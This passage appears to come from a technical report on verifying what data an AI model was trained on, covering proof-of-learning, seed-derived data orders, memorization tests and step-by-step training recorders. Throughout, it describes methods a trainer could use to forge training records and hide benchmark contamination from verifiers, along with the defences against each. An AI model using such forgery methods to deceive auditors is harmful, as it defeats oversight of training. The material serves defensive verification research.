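| None | The model did not train on B's new questions | Questions adapted from older text |
| Weight root on 10 July | The committed corpus lacks B's new questions | Training on leaked drafts outside that corpus |
| Weight root on 4 September | The committed corpus lacks B's new questions | Training on leaked drafts or the published benchmark outside that corpus |
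| Weight root on 10 September, after the test | The committed corpus lacks B's new questions | Training on B outside that corpus, and which weights earned the score |
| Corpus root on 10 July, weight root on 20 August | Neither the corpus nor the model contains anything taken from the published benchmark | Leaked drafts, inside or outside the corpus |
| Corpus root on 15 September, weight root in December, test in January | Nothing about whether the model trained on B | Whether B is in the corpus, and whether the model trained on it separately |

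If a trainer fixes a model's corpus after 1 September, the model falls into the last row, so the dates protect B only for models whose corpus was already fixed when B came out. Jacovi and colleagues make the same point about testing with new data. They say the guarantee does not hold for newer models, and authors have to keep writing new questions at considerable expense.

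## Proof-of-learning and the ways it has been forged

Timestamps do not show whether the trainer also used data outside the committed corpus, so the verifier needs evidence about the training itself. The trainer can provide a training record of the run's data order, settings and checkpoints. The verifier can test this record by replay, rerunning a recorded stretch of training to see whether it gives the recorded result.

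*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) turned replay into a protocol, mainly to settle disputes over who owns a model. A proof-of-learning is a record of training, offered as evidence that a party did the work of training a model. The verifier checks it by replaying part of the training. If a thief copies a model's weights and claims to have trained it, only the real owner can produce the record.

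Jia and colleagues count a forged record as an attack only if it passes the check and takes fewer resources than honest training, because a thief who uses as many resources as the owner did gains nothing from the theft. This standard gives little protection against a trainer that wants to hide B. That trainer already has the trained model and all the real checkpoints, so it only needs to change the part of the record that describes the data. It might also be willing to use more resources than an honest run takes.

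### Recording a run and replaying it

In Jia and colleagues' protocol, the trainer saves a checkpoint every k steps. For every step, it also records which items were in the batch, a hash of those items, and settings such as the learning rate. At the end, the trainer encrypts the record so that only the verifier can read it, signs it and gets a timestamp. A trainer with private data can withhold it until the verifier asks for particular batches. The hashes prevent the trainer from inventing new batches at that point.

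The verifier then does the following:

1. Check the starting weights. Training usually starts from random numbers drawn from a known distribution, and a statistical test shows whether the recorded weights fit it. If the trainer started from an existing model, that model needs its own proof.
2. For each epoch (one pass through the data), measure the distance between neighbouring checkpoints and select the Q largest jumps.
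3. For each selected jump, obtain the data, check the hashes and repeat the k training steps from the earlier checkpoint.
4. Accept the jump if d(W, W′) ≤ δ, where W is the recorded checkpoint, W′ is the replayed one, d is a measure of distance and δ is the tolerance.

Suppose a model has only two weights. At the end of a stretch, they are 0.30 and 0.50 in the record and 0.33 and 0.54 in the replay. The differences are 0.03 and 0.04, so the straight-line distance is 0.05. The verifier would accept this stretch with a tolerance of 0.06 and reject it with a tolerance of 0.04.

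The verifier checks the largest updates to catch a forgery in which a thief trains a new model for a short time, then splices that record onto the stolen weights. Every step would be genuine except the one that jumps between the two unrelated models. In Jia and colleagues' tests, this jump was far larger than any honest update, so checking the largest update in each of 200 epochs was enough to find it. A verifier who replayed 200 of the 78,000 steps at random would have had a 1 in 390 chance of finding it.

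This rule is much less effective at catching contamination. In the running example, if the trainer slips B into one batch, B makes up at most an eightieth of it. That batch would probably move the weights about as far as any other, so the verifier would have no particular reason to select it.

### Setting the tolerance

The tolerance has to be larger than the error of an honest replay. It also has to be much smaller than the distance between two models trained independently from scratch, or the verifier could accept an unrelated model. Jia and colleagues report errors as a fraction of that distance, so an error of 1 means the replayed model is as far from the recorded one as an independently trained model would be.

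They tested two image-recognition networks, ResNet-20 and ResNet-50, on two collections of small photographs, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, each with 50,000 training images. With 128 images per batch and 200 epochs, each run took 78,000 steps.

Replaying ResNet-20's training one step at a time gave an error of about 0.001, on a scale where 1 is roughly the distance to an unrelated model. Repeating the entire run with the same starting weights and the same batches in the same order gave an error of 0.955, so even an honest repetition ended up almost as far from the original as an unrelated model. Replay therefore works only over short stretches, though saving one checkpoint per epoch still kept the error well below 1.

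More frequent checkpoints allow a tighter tolerance but need more storage. If the trainer in the running example saved an 810 GB copy of a 405-billion-weight model every 1,000 steps, the 937 checkpoints would take up about 760 TB, more than twelve times the size of the corpus. Jia and colleagues halve their own storage by saving each weight with fewer digits.

### Why an honest replay gives different weights

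Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100, each addition gives 100.4, which it rounds back to 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and then 100.8, which it rounds to 101.

The chips that train models add many numbers in parallel, and the order of addition affects how the results are rounded. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman, Halimi and colleagues, 2024) attributes much of the variation between training runs to auto-tuning, in which the software briefly tests the speed of several methods and picks the fastest for the hardware. Different methods add numbers in different orders. The resulting errors are tiny, but they accumulate because each training step starts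 from the weights the previous one produced.

Some software has a setting that makes operations more repeatable. In Jia and colleagues' experiments, the setting reduced the error over a full ResNet-20 run from 0.955 to 0.569, but it slowed training and lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point. The setting didn't reduce the error for ResNet-50.

Srivastava and colleagues (2024) proposed a way to remove the noise instead of tolerating it. The trainer and verifier both calculate with more digits than they need and round the intermediate results. If one machine gets 7.3001 and the other 7.2999, both round to 7. Rounding fails near a boundary, since 7.5001 becomes 8 and 7.4999 becomes 7. The trainer therefore logs which way it rounded such values, and the verifier follows the log. The method produced identical weights on three types of NVIDIA chip, for ResNet-50 and for a 117-million-weight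 version of the language model GPT-2.

Identical weights also have identical hashes, so the verifier can compare two short strings instead of two complete checkpoints. Jia and colleagues had decided against hashing checkpoints because even slight noise changes the hash completely. But calculating with extra digits is slower, and the trainer has to store the rounding log. Developers of large models usually use fewer digits to save time and memory. The verifier must also follow the log only for values near a rounding boundary, because otherwise a dishonest trainer could use false entries to change the weights.

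### Synthetic data that fits chosen checkpoints

Within months of the protocol's publication, *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) described a way to forge records. An adversarial example is an input with small changes, often invisible to people, that make a model give a wrong answer. The forger makes similar changes to training images so that a training step has the effect the forger wants.

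Their simplest attack is to train a new model briefly and then construct a single batch that would move it to the stolen weights. This didn't work. On CIFAR-10, the forged record had an error of 0.28, compared with 0.03 for an honest record that took about as long to make. Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, couldn't make it work either. They point out that a CIFAR image has 3,072 numbers, while an update to ResNet-20 has 270,000, so changing the images can produce only a tiny fraction of the possible updates.

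A more successful attack avoids large updates. The thief first draws random starting weights from the expected distribution and rearranges them to resemble the stolen model, putting the largest random number where the stolen model has its largest weight, and so on. The rearranged weights still pass the statistical test. The thief then spaces checkpoints evenly between the starting weights and the stolen ones, so that each is within the tolerance of the next. Finally, the thief looks for images that hardly move the weights, so that a replay from any checkpoint ends close to where it started and therefore close to the next checkpoint.

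Finding such images is fairly easy because a model learns little from images it already classifies correctly. On CIFAR-10, the squared size of the update fell from about 61 to 0.12 after ten rounds of adjustment. Zhang and colleagues also tried a faster version that adjusts all k batches between two checkpoints together. The forger can choose how many steps the false record contains, but too few leave gaps between checkpoints that are too wide to pass, and too many make the forgery take longer than honest training. The table gives the range in which each attack worked.

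| Model and images | Steps in the honest record | Adjusting one batch at a time | Adjusting k batches together |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 78,000 | 1,000–4,000 | 1,000–6,000 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 78,000 | 1,300–1,700 | 1,500–4,000 |
| ResNet-18, ten classes from ImageNet | 20,200 | 500–3,000 | 500–18,000 |

Zhang and colleagues estimate that forging a step by adjusting one batch at a time takes 31 times as much computation as an honest step. A forged record of 1,000 steps would therefore take about 40% as much computation as the 78,000 steps of honest training. Fang and colleagues timed the published code and found that each round of adjustment takes nearly five times as much computation as that estimate assumes. By their count, even 1,000 forged steps would take more computation than honest training, although Zhang and colleagues measured shorter running times for forgery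 than for honest training.

Another of Zhang and colleagues' experiments matters more for contamination. They split CIFAR-10 into two sets with no images in common, trained a model on one set, and forged a record with images from the other. The verifier accepted the forged record even though it named none of the images the model was trained on.

Fang and colleagues reply that the attack depended on a lenient verifier. On CIFAR-100, Zhang and colleagues had used 100 steps between checkpoints and a tolerance of 0.1. When Fang and colleagues made both ten times smaller, the attack failed. The verifier should choose these settings rather than the forger.

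Committing to the data is another defence. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their attack fails if the verifier already knows the dataset, because the verifier can then check for altered images. A corpus root from before the run would also expose altered images, since they wouldn't be in the tree. Zhang and colleagues also considered replacing replay with a cryptographic proof of the entire training run, but judged the overhead overwhelming.

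### Updates smaller than the tolerance

Fang and colleagues found a forgery that takes much less computation and doesn't need special images. The thief again places checkpoints along a straight line between random starting weights and the stolen model, but records a learning rate close to zero. Suppose neighbouring checkpoints are 0.001 apart and the verifier accepts a difference of up to 0.008. When the verifier replays training from one checkpoint, the weights barely move, so they end about 0.001 from the next checkpoint and pass. The recorded data can be random, since it has almost no effect on the weights at that learning rate.

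The thief needs only about one arithmetic operation per weight for each checkpoint, less work than running the model once on a batch. In Fang and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the forged records passed even when the verifier replayed every update. A full replay therefore gives no protection if the tolerance is larger than the updates being checked.

Their remedy is to make the tolerance depend on the size of the updates. The verifier rejects the stretch if the recorded and replayed updates differ by more than the length of the smaller one. In the example, the recorded update has a length of 0.001 and the replayed update is almost zero, so the permitted difference is almost zero and the forgery fails. The rule also limits how much the two updates can differ in direction. It stopped all the forgeries that Fang and colleagues tested, but they couldn't prove that it would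 stop every future one.

The verifier could also require a plausible schedule of learning rates, preferably one the trainer committed to before the run. That would expose a record with a learning rate close to zero throughout, but not a trainer who used the normal learning rate and misreported a few items in a batch.

### Faking the steps that nobody replays

Selecting only the largest updates creates a different weakness. A forger who knows that the verifier will replay the five largest updates in each epoch can make five genuine updates with a high learning rate, then fill the rest of the epoch with invented checkpoints that are closer together. Fang and colleagues tried this with ResNet-20 and ResNet-50, and the verifier selected the genuine updates every time, so the forger had to do real training only for those updates.

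Jia and colleagues foresaw this weakness. They suggested replaying more of the updates, adding some chosen at random, or testing the model's accuracy during the run, because unusually large updates tend to reduce it. Random selection works better if the trainer has already committed to the record, though a single false update can still be missed by chance.

Fang and colleagues looked for a partial check as reliable as a full one. The verifier would have to find a smaller set of steps that always includes an invalid step whenever the record contains one. They don't know how to choose such a set, and they consider the size of an update a poor guide because it doesn't show how one step depends on others.

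Fang and colleagues also tested whether a thief could, with little computation, produce a record in which every step is genuine. The thief would have to start from new random weights and reach the stolen model by real training. When they trained ResNet-20 repeatedly, changing only the random choices, the resulting weight vectors were about 71 units apart, more than the length of a single model's vector, about 55. They then tried training a new model on one image at a time, and no image moved it closer to the target model. They concluded that no known method would work.

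This result is reassuring for owners worried about theft, but it doesn't apply to a trainer hiding B. The thief fails because they have to find a path to the final weights, whereas the trainer already has the path and can keep every checkpoint.

### Different data, nearly the same weights

*On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) studies how a trainer could fake unlearning, which means removing the effect of someone's data from a model after they withdraw permission. The trainer is supposed to retrain without that data, but might instead keep the old model and change the training record so that the data never appears. A trainer could use the same technique, known as data forging, to hide the use of a particular dataset.

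A forger can substitute one batch of data for another because each training step uses the average of the adjustments computed from the items in a batch. Suppose a model has a single weight, and a batch contains one item that would raise it by 6 and another that would raise it by 2, for an average of 4. A different batch, with items that would raise the weight by 5 and 3, has the same effect. Real models have millions or billions of weights, so the forger can normally find only an approximate match.

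To find a match, Thudi and colleagues randomly sample items from the data that the trainer is willing to admit to. They assemble many candidate batches from these items, calculate the update each one gives, and keep the batch whose result is closest to the real next checkpoint. Trying 1,000 candidates to replace the one batch that contained B would take about as much computation as 1,000 training steps, or roughly 0.1% of the 937,500 steps in the running example.

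The forged record leaves out the hidden item that the model actually trained on, but it leads to practically the same weights as the real record. Thudi and colleagues conclude that even a complete training record can't formally prove that a data point was absent from training. They say a trainer can only prove that it ran a particular algorithm, and has to provide evidence that outsiders can audit.

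Thudi and colleagues also proved that, for datasets drawn from the same source, the probability of finding a match approaches 1 as batches grow. According to Suliman and colleagues, Kong and colleagues later made the search more efficient and pointed out that a forged record could be used to rebut statistical evidence that a model had trained on a particular item. Another later version of the method replaces each unwanted image with the most similar permitted image of the same class.

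Thudi's group took the idea of searching for suitable batches from work by Shumailov and colleagues, who had shown that a trainer can steer a model by choosing the order of its data. With the right order, ordinary data can slow learning, stop it, or teach the model behaviour that isn't in the dataset. Even with a true record, a trainer might arrange clean documents so that their updates resemble those that B would have produced. The corpus wouldn't contain B, and an exact replay would match, but the model might still have an unfair advantage on the test. To prevent this, someone other than the trainer would have to control the order, or the trainer would have to derive it from a random value that it couldn't choose.

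### How close the forgeries come

Suliman and colleagues measured honest replay errors for several kinds of network, including transformers (the design behind language models), and compared them with the errors from published forging methods. The forged batches often produced weights several orders of magnitude further from the recorded ones than honest replays did, so a verifier who sets the tolerance at the level of the hardware noise would catch them easily.

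Baluta and colleagues had argued that verification should allow no error. According to Suliman and colleagues, Baluta's group proved that the existing forging methods can't reproduce an update exactly, so any difference would expose the forgery. Suliman and colleagues consider this rule practical only if the verifier has the original hardware and software. Srivastava and colleagues' controlled rounding relaxes that condition by giving identical results on different chips.

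A better forging method might still find an exact match. For fully connected networks, Suliman and colleagues express the search for one as a system of linear equations. The system may have infinitely many solutions, but most aren't valid training data. A solution might require a pixel with a brightness of −40, or an image labeled 70% cat and 30% truck where the dataset allows only one label. The researchers conjecture, but haven't proved, that finding a valid solution is computationally infeasible even for very simple models.

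*The Measure of Deception* (2025) shows that the data points that would give nearly the same update as a particular point occupy only a small volume of the space of possible data points, so a random guess is unlikely to produce a forgery. However, a determined forger would search rather than guess. The analysis also covers only the replacement of data in a single step, and does not settle whether a forger could allow a small error in one step and correct it in later ones.

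Another defense against forging is to restrict how the trainer selects its data. *zkUnlearner* (2025), a framework for proving in zero knowledge that a trainer has removed data from a model, includes countermeasures to both the random search and the replacement with similar items. Its definition of forgery also lets the false batch differ in size from the real one, which gives the forger more freedom than a one-for-one swap. Resistance to two known attacks doesn't rule out others, and Reuel and colleagues list a proof-of-learning that withstands adversaries as an open problem.

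### Hiding a benchmark in a large batch

The experiments on forging may make the task look harder than it would be for a trainer hiding a few benchmark questions. Such a trainer can leave nearly all of the batch unchanged. Suppose a batch has N items of equal length, and the trainer replaces m of them in the record. With the simplest training method, the replay differs from the real result by

η × (m/N) × ‖g_B − g_R‖

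where η is the learning rate, g_B is the average gradient (the adjustment that the data calls for) of the hidden items, and g_R is the average gradient of their replacements. The difference shrinks as the hidden items make up less of the batch.

In the running example, m/N would be 1/80 if the trainer put all of B into one batch, and 1/80,000 if it put each question in a different batch. In a batch of 128 images, as in Jia and colleagues' experiments, one image has a share of 1/128, or 625 times 1/80,000. Choosing replacements with similar gradients would reduce the difference further. Suliman and colleagues' finding that forgeries stand out from hardware noise might therefore not hold for one question in a very large batch. Testing this would require batches of that size and the numerical precision that developers use.

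Spreading B out would put false entries in 1,000 batches and give the verifier more chances to replay one. But if the difference a false batch makes to the replay is within the tolerance, the verifier can replay every step without noticing anything wrong.

Controlled rounding would solve this part of the problem if the trainer accepted the overhead. With a tolerance of zero, a record with even one question replaced would almost certainly fail at the affected step, unless the trainer could find an exact forgery. The verifier would still have to replay that step to detect the change.

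Committing to the order of the corpus before training would also help, because the trainer would have to choose what to record before it knows the weights that B will produce, and could no longer search for convenient replacements after the run. Jia and colleagues' batch hashes don't provide this protection if the trainer submits them only at the end, when it has had time to forge the entire record. Even with an early commitment, the trainer could still commit to a harmless document and secretly train on B instead, hoping the difference is small enough to pass.

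A successful replay therefore shows that the recorded data could have produced the recorded weights, to within the tolerance, but it doesn't rule out other data. To check a claim that a model didn't train on B, the verifier needs a tolerance small enough to reveal a single replaced question and a data order that the trainer couldn't adjust to suit the finished model.

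## Proof-of-training-data from seeds, checkpoints and memorization

Choi and colleagues' 2023 protocol ties the data order to the corpus, so the trainer can't change the order afterwards. It also adds a check that takes far less compute than replay, so the verifier can apply it to the whole run and replay only the stretches that look suspicious. Earlier that year, *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* defined a similar problem that also covered the training settings, but didn't solve it.

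Choi and colleagues' definition requires the verifier to accept honest records and reject false ones. In symbols, the second condition is

Pr[V(D, M, J, W*) = 0] ≥ 1 − δ₂ for any feasible forgery with D ≠ D*

V is the verifier's procedure, which returns 0 to reject. M is the training settings, and J is the series of checkpoints. The allowed error δ₂ must be below one half. The forger knows the whole true record, as a trainer hiding B would, and can change everything except the final weights W*.

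Proof-of-training-data is stricter than proof-of-learning, which only has to resist forgeries that require less computation than honest training. A proof-of-training-data can also serve as a proof-of-learning, because the size of the dataset shows how much computation the training took.

Replay alone can't meet this standard, because a forger could declare the finished weights as the starting weights and record no training. The protocol therefore restricts how a run may begin and the order in which it uses its data.

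### A data order derived from the corpus

Training software uses random numbers to set the starting weights and shuffle the documents. It gets them from a pseudorandom generator, a program that expands a short number, the seed, into a long series that looks random but is the same every time. Trainers normally pick any seed they like. In Choi and colleagues' protocol, the trainer has to calculate it from the corpus:

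s = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₐ) ∘ r)

Here H is a hash function, d₁ to dₐ are the documents, ∘ joins strings, and r is a 32-bit number that the trainer chooses so that it can run several experiments on the same data. One public generator turns s into the starting weights and another turns it into the data order. The trainer holds back the last documents in that order from training and uses them as a validation set.

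Changing a single bit of one document changes its hash, and therefore the seed, the starting weights and the entire order of the training data. Suppose the trainer trains the model on a corpus that includes B, then declares a corpus without B's 1,000 items. The shorter corpus gives a different seed, so the starting weights no longer match the first checkpoint. The trainer can't fix the mismatch by substituting harmless batches with similar effects, because each substitution would change the seed again.

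The seed also blocks forgeries that use synthetic data. To design a batch that moves the weights in a chosen direction, a forger must know the weights at that step. But calculating even the starting weights requires the complete corpus, so the forger would have to write every document before knowing any of the weights.

A trainer could still try many of the about 4.3 billion values of r and keep the most convenient result, and tiny edits to the corpus would give it more seeds to try. If the hash function behaves like a random one, the trainer can do no better than trying seeds one at a time. A verifier could prevent this search by supplying a random number after the trainer has committed to the corpus. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* also draws its batches from a seed, and it adds a private version in which the trainer hides which examples it drew and proves in zero knowledge that they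 belong to the committed dataset.

A forger might also look for a seed from which honest training on other data would end at W*. Choi and colleagues argue informally that this is infeasible. Rearranging the units within a layer, along with their connections, doesn't change what the network computes. Even ten units have 3.6 million arrangements, and real layers have hundreds or thousands of units. Rearranging the initial weights this way rearranges the final weights in the same way, so a random seed is no more likely to lead to W* than to any of its equivalents. The argument assumes that these equivalents are far apart. It fails for simple linear models, which reach nearly the same weights from any starting point, and the researchers leave the exact conditions to future work.

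The protocol requires the data before training starts. Developers who add data in stages can calculate a new seed for each stage, provided each dataset is large enough that they can't try every order. The protocol doesn't work for reinforcement learning, because the model generates its data during training.

The seed also does not stop a trainer from following the declared order but inserting batches from a second dataset between the declared ones. Other checks have to deal with that.

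### Memorization right after training

The cheaper check relies on a side effect of training. For a while after a model trains on a document, it predicts that document better than similar text it hasn't seen. Researchers measure prediction with a number called the loss, which is lower when the model predicts better. For a document d and a checkpoint W, Choi and colleagues define memorization as

M(d, W) = (average loss on the validation set) − (loss on d)

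Suppose the average validation loss is 3.25 at one checkpoint and the loss on the document is 3.24, so M, the difference between them, is 0.01. At the next checkpoint the two losses are 3.20 and 3.05, so M is 0.15. The jump of 0.14 suggests that the model trained on the document between the two checkpoints. A drop in the document's loss alone would be weaker evidence, because a model that is still improving predicts nearly all text better at each checkpoint.

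M should peak at the first checkpoint after the model trains on the document. Before that, the document's loss is about average. Training on the document directly lowers its loss. Later steps adjust the same weights to fit other documents and gradually undo part of the effect.

A single document is weak evidence, because some texts are easier to predict than others. To check a claimed order, the verifier samples documents from a segment (the stretch between two checkpoints) and counts how many have a jump above the median for the corpus. If the claimed order were unrelated to the training, about half of them would be above the median, and a count of 65 or more out of 100 would occur about 0.2% of the time. The verifier can combine samples from all the segments into a stronger test of the whole order.

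This addresses a weakness of proof-of-learning, where a forger could invent the checkpoints that the verifier wouldn't replay. An invented checkpoint doesn't come from training on the declared documents, so it lacks the expected jump. Checking for the jump takes little enough compute that the verifier can do it for every segment.

### Estimating how much data the trainer skipped

The verifier can also estimate the share of a segment's declared documents that the trainer left out. It first finds the jump that separates the lowest tenth of validation documents from the rest. Documents that the model trained on should rarely fall below that line, whereas about a tenth of the skipped ones should, since skipped documents are as new to the model as the validation set. If the trainer skipped a share q at random, the share of declared documents below the line should be

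F = (1 − q) × f + q × 10%

where f is the share of trained documents below it. The first term can't be negative, so q is at most F divided by 10%.

Suppose f is 1%. In an honest segment F is also 1%, and the verifier learns that the trainer skipped at most 10% of the documents. If the trainer skipped half, F is 5.5% and this upper limit rises to 55%. A high limit doesn't prove that the trainer skipped any documents, so the verifier would replay that segment to check.

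The calculation assumes that the trainer skips documents at random. A trainer could instead skip near-copies of other documents in the segment. The estimate would then be too low, because the model would learn to predict the near-copies anyway, though skipping them would also affect the model less.

### Results on GPT-2 and Pythia

Choi and colleagues ran their main experiments on a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights. They trained it on a public collection of web pages for 18,000 steps, or about 8.8 billion tokens, and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. They also examined Pythia models with 70 million, 410 million and 1 billion weights. EleutherAI, the research group behind Pythia, publishes the models' checkpoints and the exact order of their training data.

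In GPT-2, average memorization of each data segment was highest at the checkpoint immediately after it. The pattern also appeared in two-epoch training, and disappeared when the checkpoints were tested against a false data order. It was weaker late in training, when the learning rate is low. Near the end of the smallest Pythia model's run, documents from the latest segment were hard to distinguish from unseen ones. The pattern remained clear in the largest Pythia model, which is encouraging for frontier models, although those are hundreds of times larger.

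A sample of 1% of the documents was usually enough. For every segment, the verifier calculates the loss on that sample at two checkpoints, and on two comparison samples of the same size. Calculating a loss takes about a third as much computation as training on the same text, so the total is 4 × 1% × 1/3, or 1.3% of the original run's computation. For a run that cost $60 million to $120 million, this would cost about $0.8 million to $1.6 million, not counting any replays.

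The researchers then simulated four kinds of false record:

| False record | How they simulated it | Memorization test | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two runs glued together | Switched to a second run after the ninth checkpoint | Memory of earlier segments ended abruptly | A sudden jump in the weights |
| Interpolated checkpoints | Drew a straight line from the fifth checkpoint to a final model | The usual peaks were missing | None in the validation loss, which the forger could keep smooth |
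| Skipped data | Left out 5%, 50% or 95% of the data | The estimate separated all three from honest training | Replay could confirm it |
| Added data | Put 50% more web text, or 5% more data from GitHub, into one segment | No visible difference | The weights moved unusually far |

Gluing the later part of a second run onto the first would let a trainer hide everything that happened in the second run before the switch. The memorization test detects this because a real checkpoint still shows slight memorization of data from several earlier segments, while a checkpoint from another run shows none for the first run's data.

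To detect skipped data, the researchers repeated the test with 20 random samples of 1% of the data. The estimate distinguished even a 5% omission from an honest segment, so the test would have a good chance of catching a company that left out much of a large safety dataset it claimed to have used.

### Why added data is harder to find

The memorization test can reveal skipped data because the trainer has declared it, so the verifier can measure how well the model predicts it. The verifier has no list of undeclared data to test. If the trainer uses every declared document plus some others, every document the verifier samples will still show the expected jump. In the experiment with 50% more web text, the undeclared data amounted to about 250 million tokens, and the test showed no difference.

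The verifier therefore has to rely on how far the weights moved between checkpoints. They normally move further with more training or with unfamiliar kinds of data, which is why a much smaller addition was detectable from GitHub than from the web. If a trainer adds data to every segment, none will stand out, so the verifier has to replay some at random to learn how far the weights should have moved.

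Even the smallest addition they tried was far larger than a benchmark, at about 25 million tokens, or more than 120 copies of B. In the running example, with a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, each segment has 16 billion tokens. A 5% addition would be 800 million tokens, or 4,000 copies of B, while a single copy would be 1/80,000 of the segment.

Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method "does not address small-scale data additions, and thus cannot yet detect copyright violations". The same limitation applies to benchmark contamination. The trainer could also keep the segment's length normal by removing as much declared text as it adds. The researchers note that a large swap would show up as skipped data, but for B the missing share would be thousands of times smaller than the 5% they tested. They also leave open whether a trainer could hide a larger addition by temporarily using a lower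 learning rate than it reports.

A later comparison supports their assessment. Liu and Sharma compared the protocol with their own, varying the number of tokens the trainer added. The statistical check couldn't reliably detect the additions. They explain that a model can show the expected memorization of all its declared data and still have trained on other data.

### Looking for B itself

Unlike most undeclared data, a benchmark is available to the verifier. The verifier can therefore measure memorization of the benchmark at every checkpoint and look for a jump, whether or not the trainer declared it. Choi and colleagues list checking for a particular data point among a verifier's possible aims, but their experiments don't test this.

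Such a test would probably work best if the trainer had used B many times in one segment. A single exposure is harder to find. Suppose that after one exposure, each question's jump has a 55% chance of exceeding the median for unseen text, instead of 50%. About 550 of the 1,000 questions would then exceed it, which would happen by chance less than once in a thousand tests. But the verifier doesn't know when the exposure happened and has to examine all 937 checkpoints, so it should expect roughly one false alarm of that size in an honest run. If the trainer spread the questions across the run, each segment would contain only about one of them, and no checkpoint would stand out.

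The verifier also needs a fair comparison. If a segment contains many chemistry textbooks, the model will get better at predicting chemistry questions it has never seen. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (2024) addresses this with canaries, which are invented texts picked at random from a set of candidates and planted in the data. The candidates that weren't picked serve as the comparison.

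The creators of a benchmark B with 1,000 questions could test whether a model trained on it by writing ten versions of each question that differ only in an arbitrary detail, such as a name, and publishing one chosen at random. A model that had never seen B would assign the published version the highest probability of the ten for about 100 questions. If it did so for at least 150, the probability of this happening by chance would be below one in a million, which would be good evidence that the model trained on B. A count near 100 wouldn't rule this out, since the trainer could have changed the names or translated the questions first.

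### Later work on training order

The published follow-ups mostly extend the parts of the protocol that test declared data. In *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) show that a finished model retains a measurable trace of the order in which it saw its data. They aim to detect whether someone has built a product on another developer's model. They measure how well the suspect model predicts a sample of texts from the developer's training run, then correlate the results with the texts' positions in that run. A model unconnected to the run should show no correlation, because the order was random.

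The correlations were only between 0.001 and 0.1, but large samples make such small effects detectable. Chance alone would produce a correlation of 0.01 or more about one time in six with 10,000 texts, but only about once in 10²³ trials with a million. Unlike Choi and colleagues' test, this one doesn't need intermediate checkpoints.

It also appears to have exposed a false declaration. EleutherAI's documentation says that a Pythia model with 2.8 billion weights trained on a deduplicated version of its dataset. The model's predictions instead matched the order of the original version, with a p-value (the probability of so strong a match by chance) of 10⁻⁶⁰. Kuditipudi and colleagues could discover this only because EleutherAI had published both orders.

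In OLMo, a family of open models, the trace left by the order of the first epoch was still detectable after another 544 billion tokens of training, and in a later version after 2.3 trillion. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that developers who want to keep their corpus secret could disclose only the relative order of its Wikipedia articles, which would be enough to test part of a declared order. Choi and colleagues' protocol, by contrast, requires the trainer to show the verifier its data, weights and code, possibly on a secure computer.

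*Fresh in memory* (2025) reports a related trace in a model's activations (the numbers it computes as it processes text). After a model was fine-tuned on six datasets in turn, a single direction in its activations separated unseen data from older data, and older data from the most recent. Another 30 epochs on a mixture of all the data didn't erase the order, so recency can't be the whole explanation. A verifier might one day use activations to recognise text that a model has seen, but this experiment didn't involve a trainer trying to hide anything.

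Researchers who study arms-control-style treaties on AI have adopted the protocol as part of larger systems. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) combines replay and memorization tests with snapshots that individual chips save during training, ideally with a signature. The trainer's record would have to lead to those snapshots as well as to the checkpoints the trainer chose to present. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests accounting for all the trainer's chips, which would limit the computation available for forging a record. It calls the random data order and the memorization test powerful defences, but notes that few experiments have tested them.

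It also describes an attack in which the trainer submits a program that looks like training software but overwrites the weights with values hidden in the "data". Replay would reproduce the declared result exactly, because the verifier would be running the same program. The verifier therefore also has to inspect the code and confirm that each update is a training step.

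## Recording and attesting each training step as it runs

If a verifier replays a run afterwards, a dishonest trainer has time to prepare a false record, and the verifier has to allow for differences between its hardware and the trainer's. A recorder that runs beside the training program reduces both problems. It commits to the data, the weights and the optimizer state as each step happens, and can repeat a step moments later on the same machine. The optimizer is the part of the software that adjusts the weights, and its state is usually a set of running averages of past adjustments that influence later steps.

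The recorder has to run on the trainer's own machines, so the verifier needs some assurance that the trainer hasn't tampered with it. Liu and Sharma's Training Witnesses system relies on software that is hard to alter. Other researchers use processors that protect a program from the machine's owner.

### The record of a run

In Liu and Sharma's system, the first entry in the record fixes the starting weights and optimizer state, a hash of the training program, the settings, and a one-time number that identifies this attempt. The recorder then does the following at every step:

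1. It hashes the declared batch and the optimizer state, and takes a short fingerprint of the weights.
2. After the trainer's program has run the step, it records the new optimizer state and weights in the same way.
3. It computes a random number from these values, the previous entry and a secret, and uses the number to decide whether to check the step.
4. If it checks the step, it restores the earlier weights and optimizer state, runs the declared program on the declared batch again, and compares the results.

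The trainer therefore has to commit to a result before knowing whether the recorder will check it. The trainer also can't try different batches until it finds one that will escape a check, because it doesn't know the secret.

Every entry contains a signature and a hash of the previous entry. The recorder uses each signing key once, derives the next key from it with a one-way function, and discards the old one. Someone who steals the current key can't use it to sign new versions of earlier entries.

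The weights and optimizer state at the end of one recorded step must match those at the start of the next. If the trainer secretly runs an extra step on benchmark B between two recorded steps, they won't match, and the recorder can detect this without replaying any steps. To evade this check, the trainer would have to declare a harmless batch and train on a different one within a recorded step, which only a replay can reveal.

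As with a replay after the run, a trainer could hide B inside the training program. Liu and Sharma limit the program's size, but B is only about 800 kB of text, and less when compressed. Unless the limit is tight, the verifier still has to inspect the code.

### A fingerprint of the weights

Recording all the weights at every step would be too slow, so the recorder multiplies each row of weights by a few fixed vectors and hashes the results. Suppose a row contains two weights, 0.30 and 0.50, and the only vector is (0.6, 0.8). The result is 0.6 × 0.30 + 0.8 × 0.50 = 0.58. Changing the first weight to 0.40 gives 0.64, which changes the hash. However, some changes go undetected, because weights of 0.34 and 0.47 also give 0.58 and therefore the same hash.

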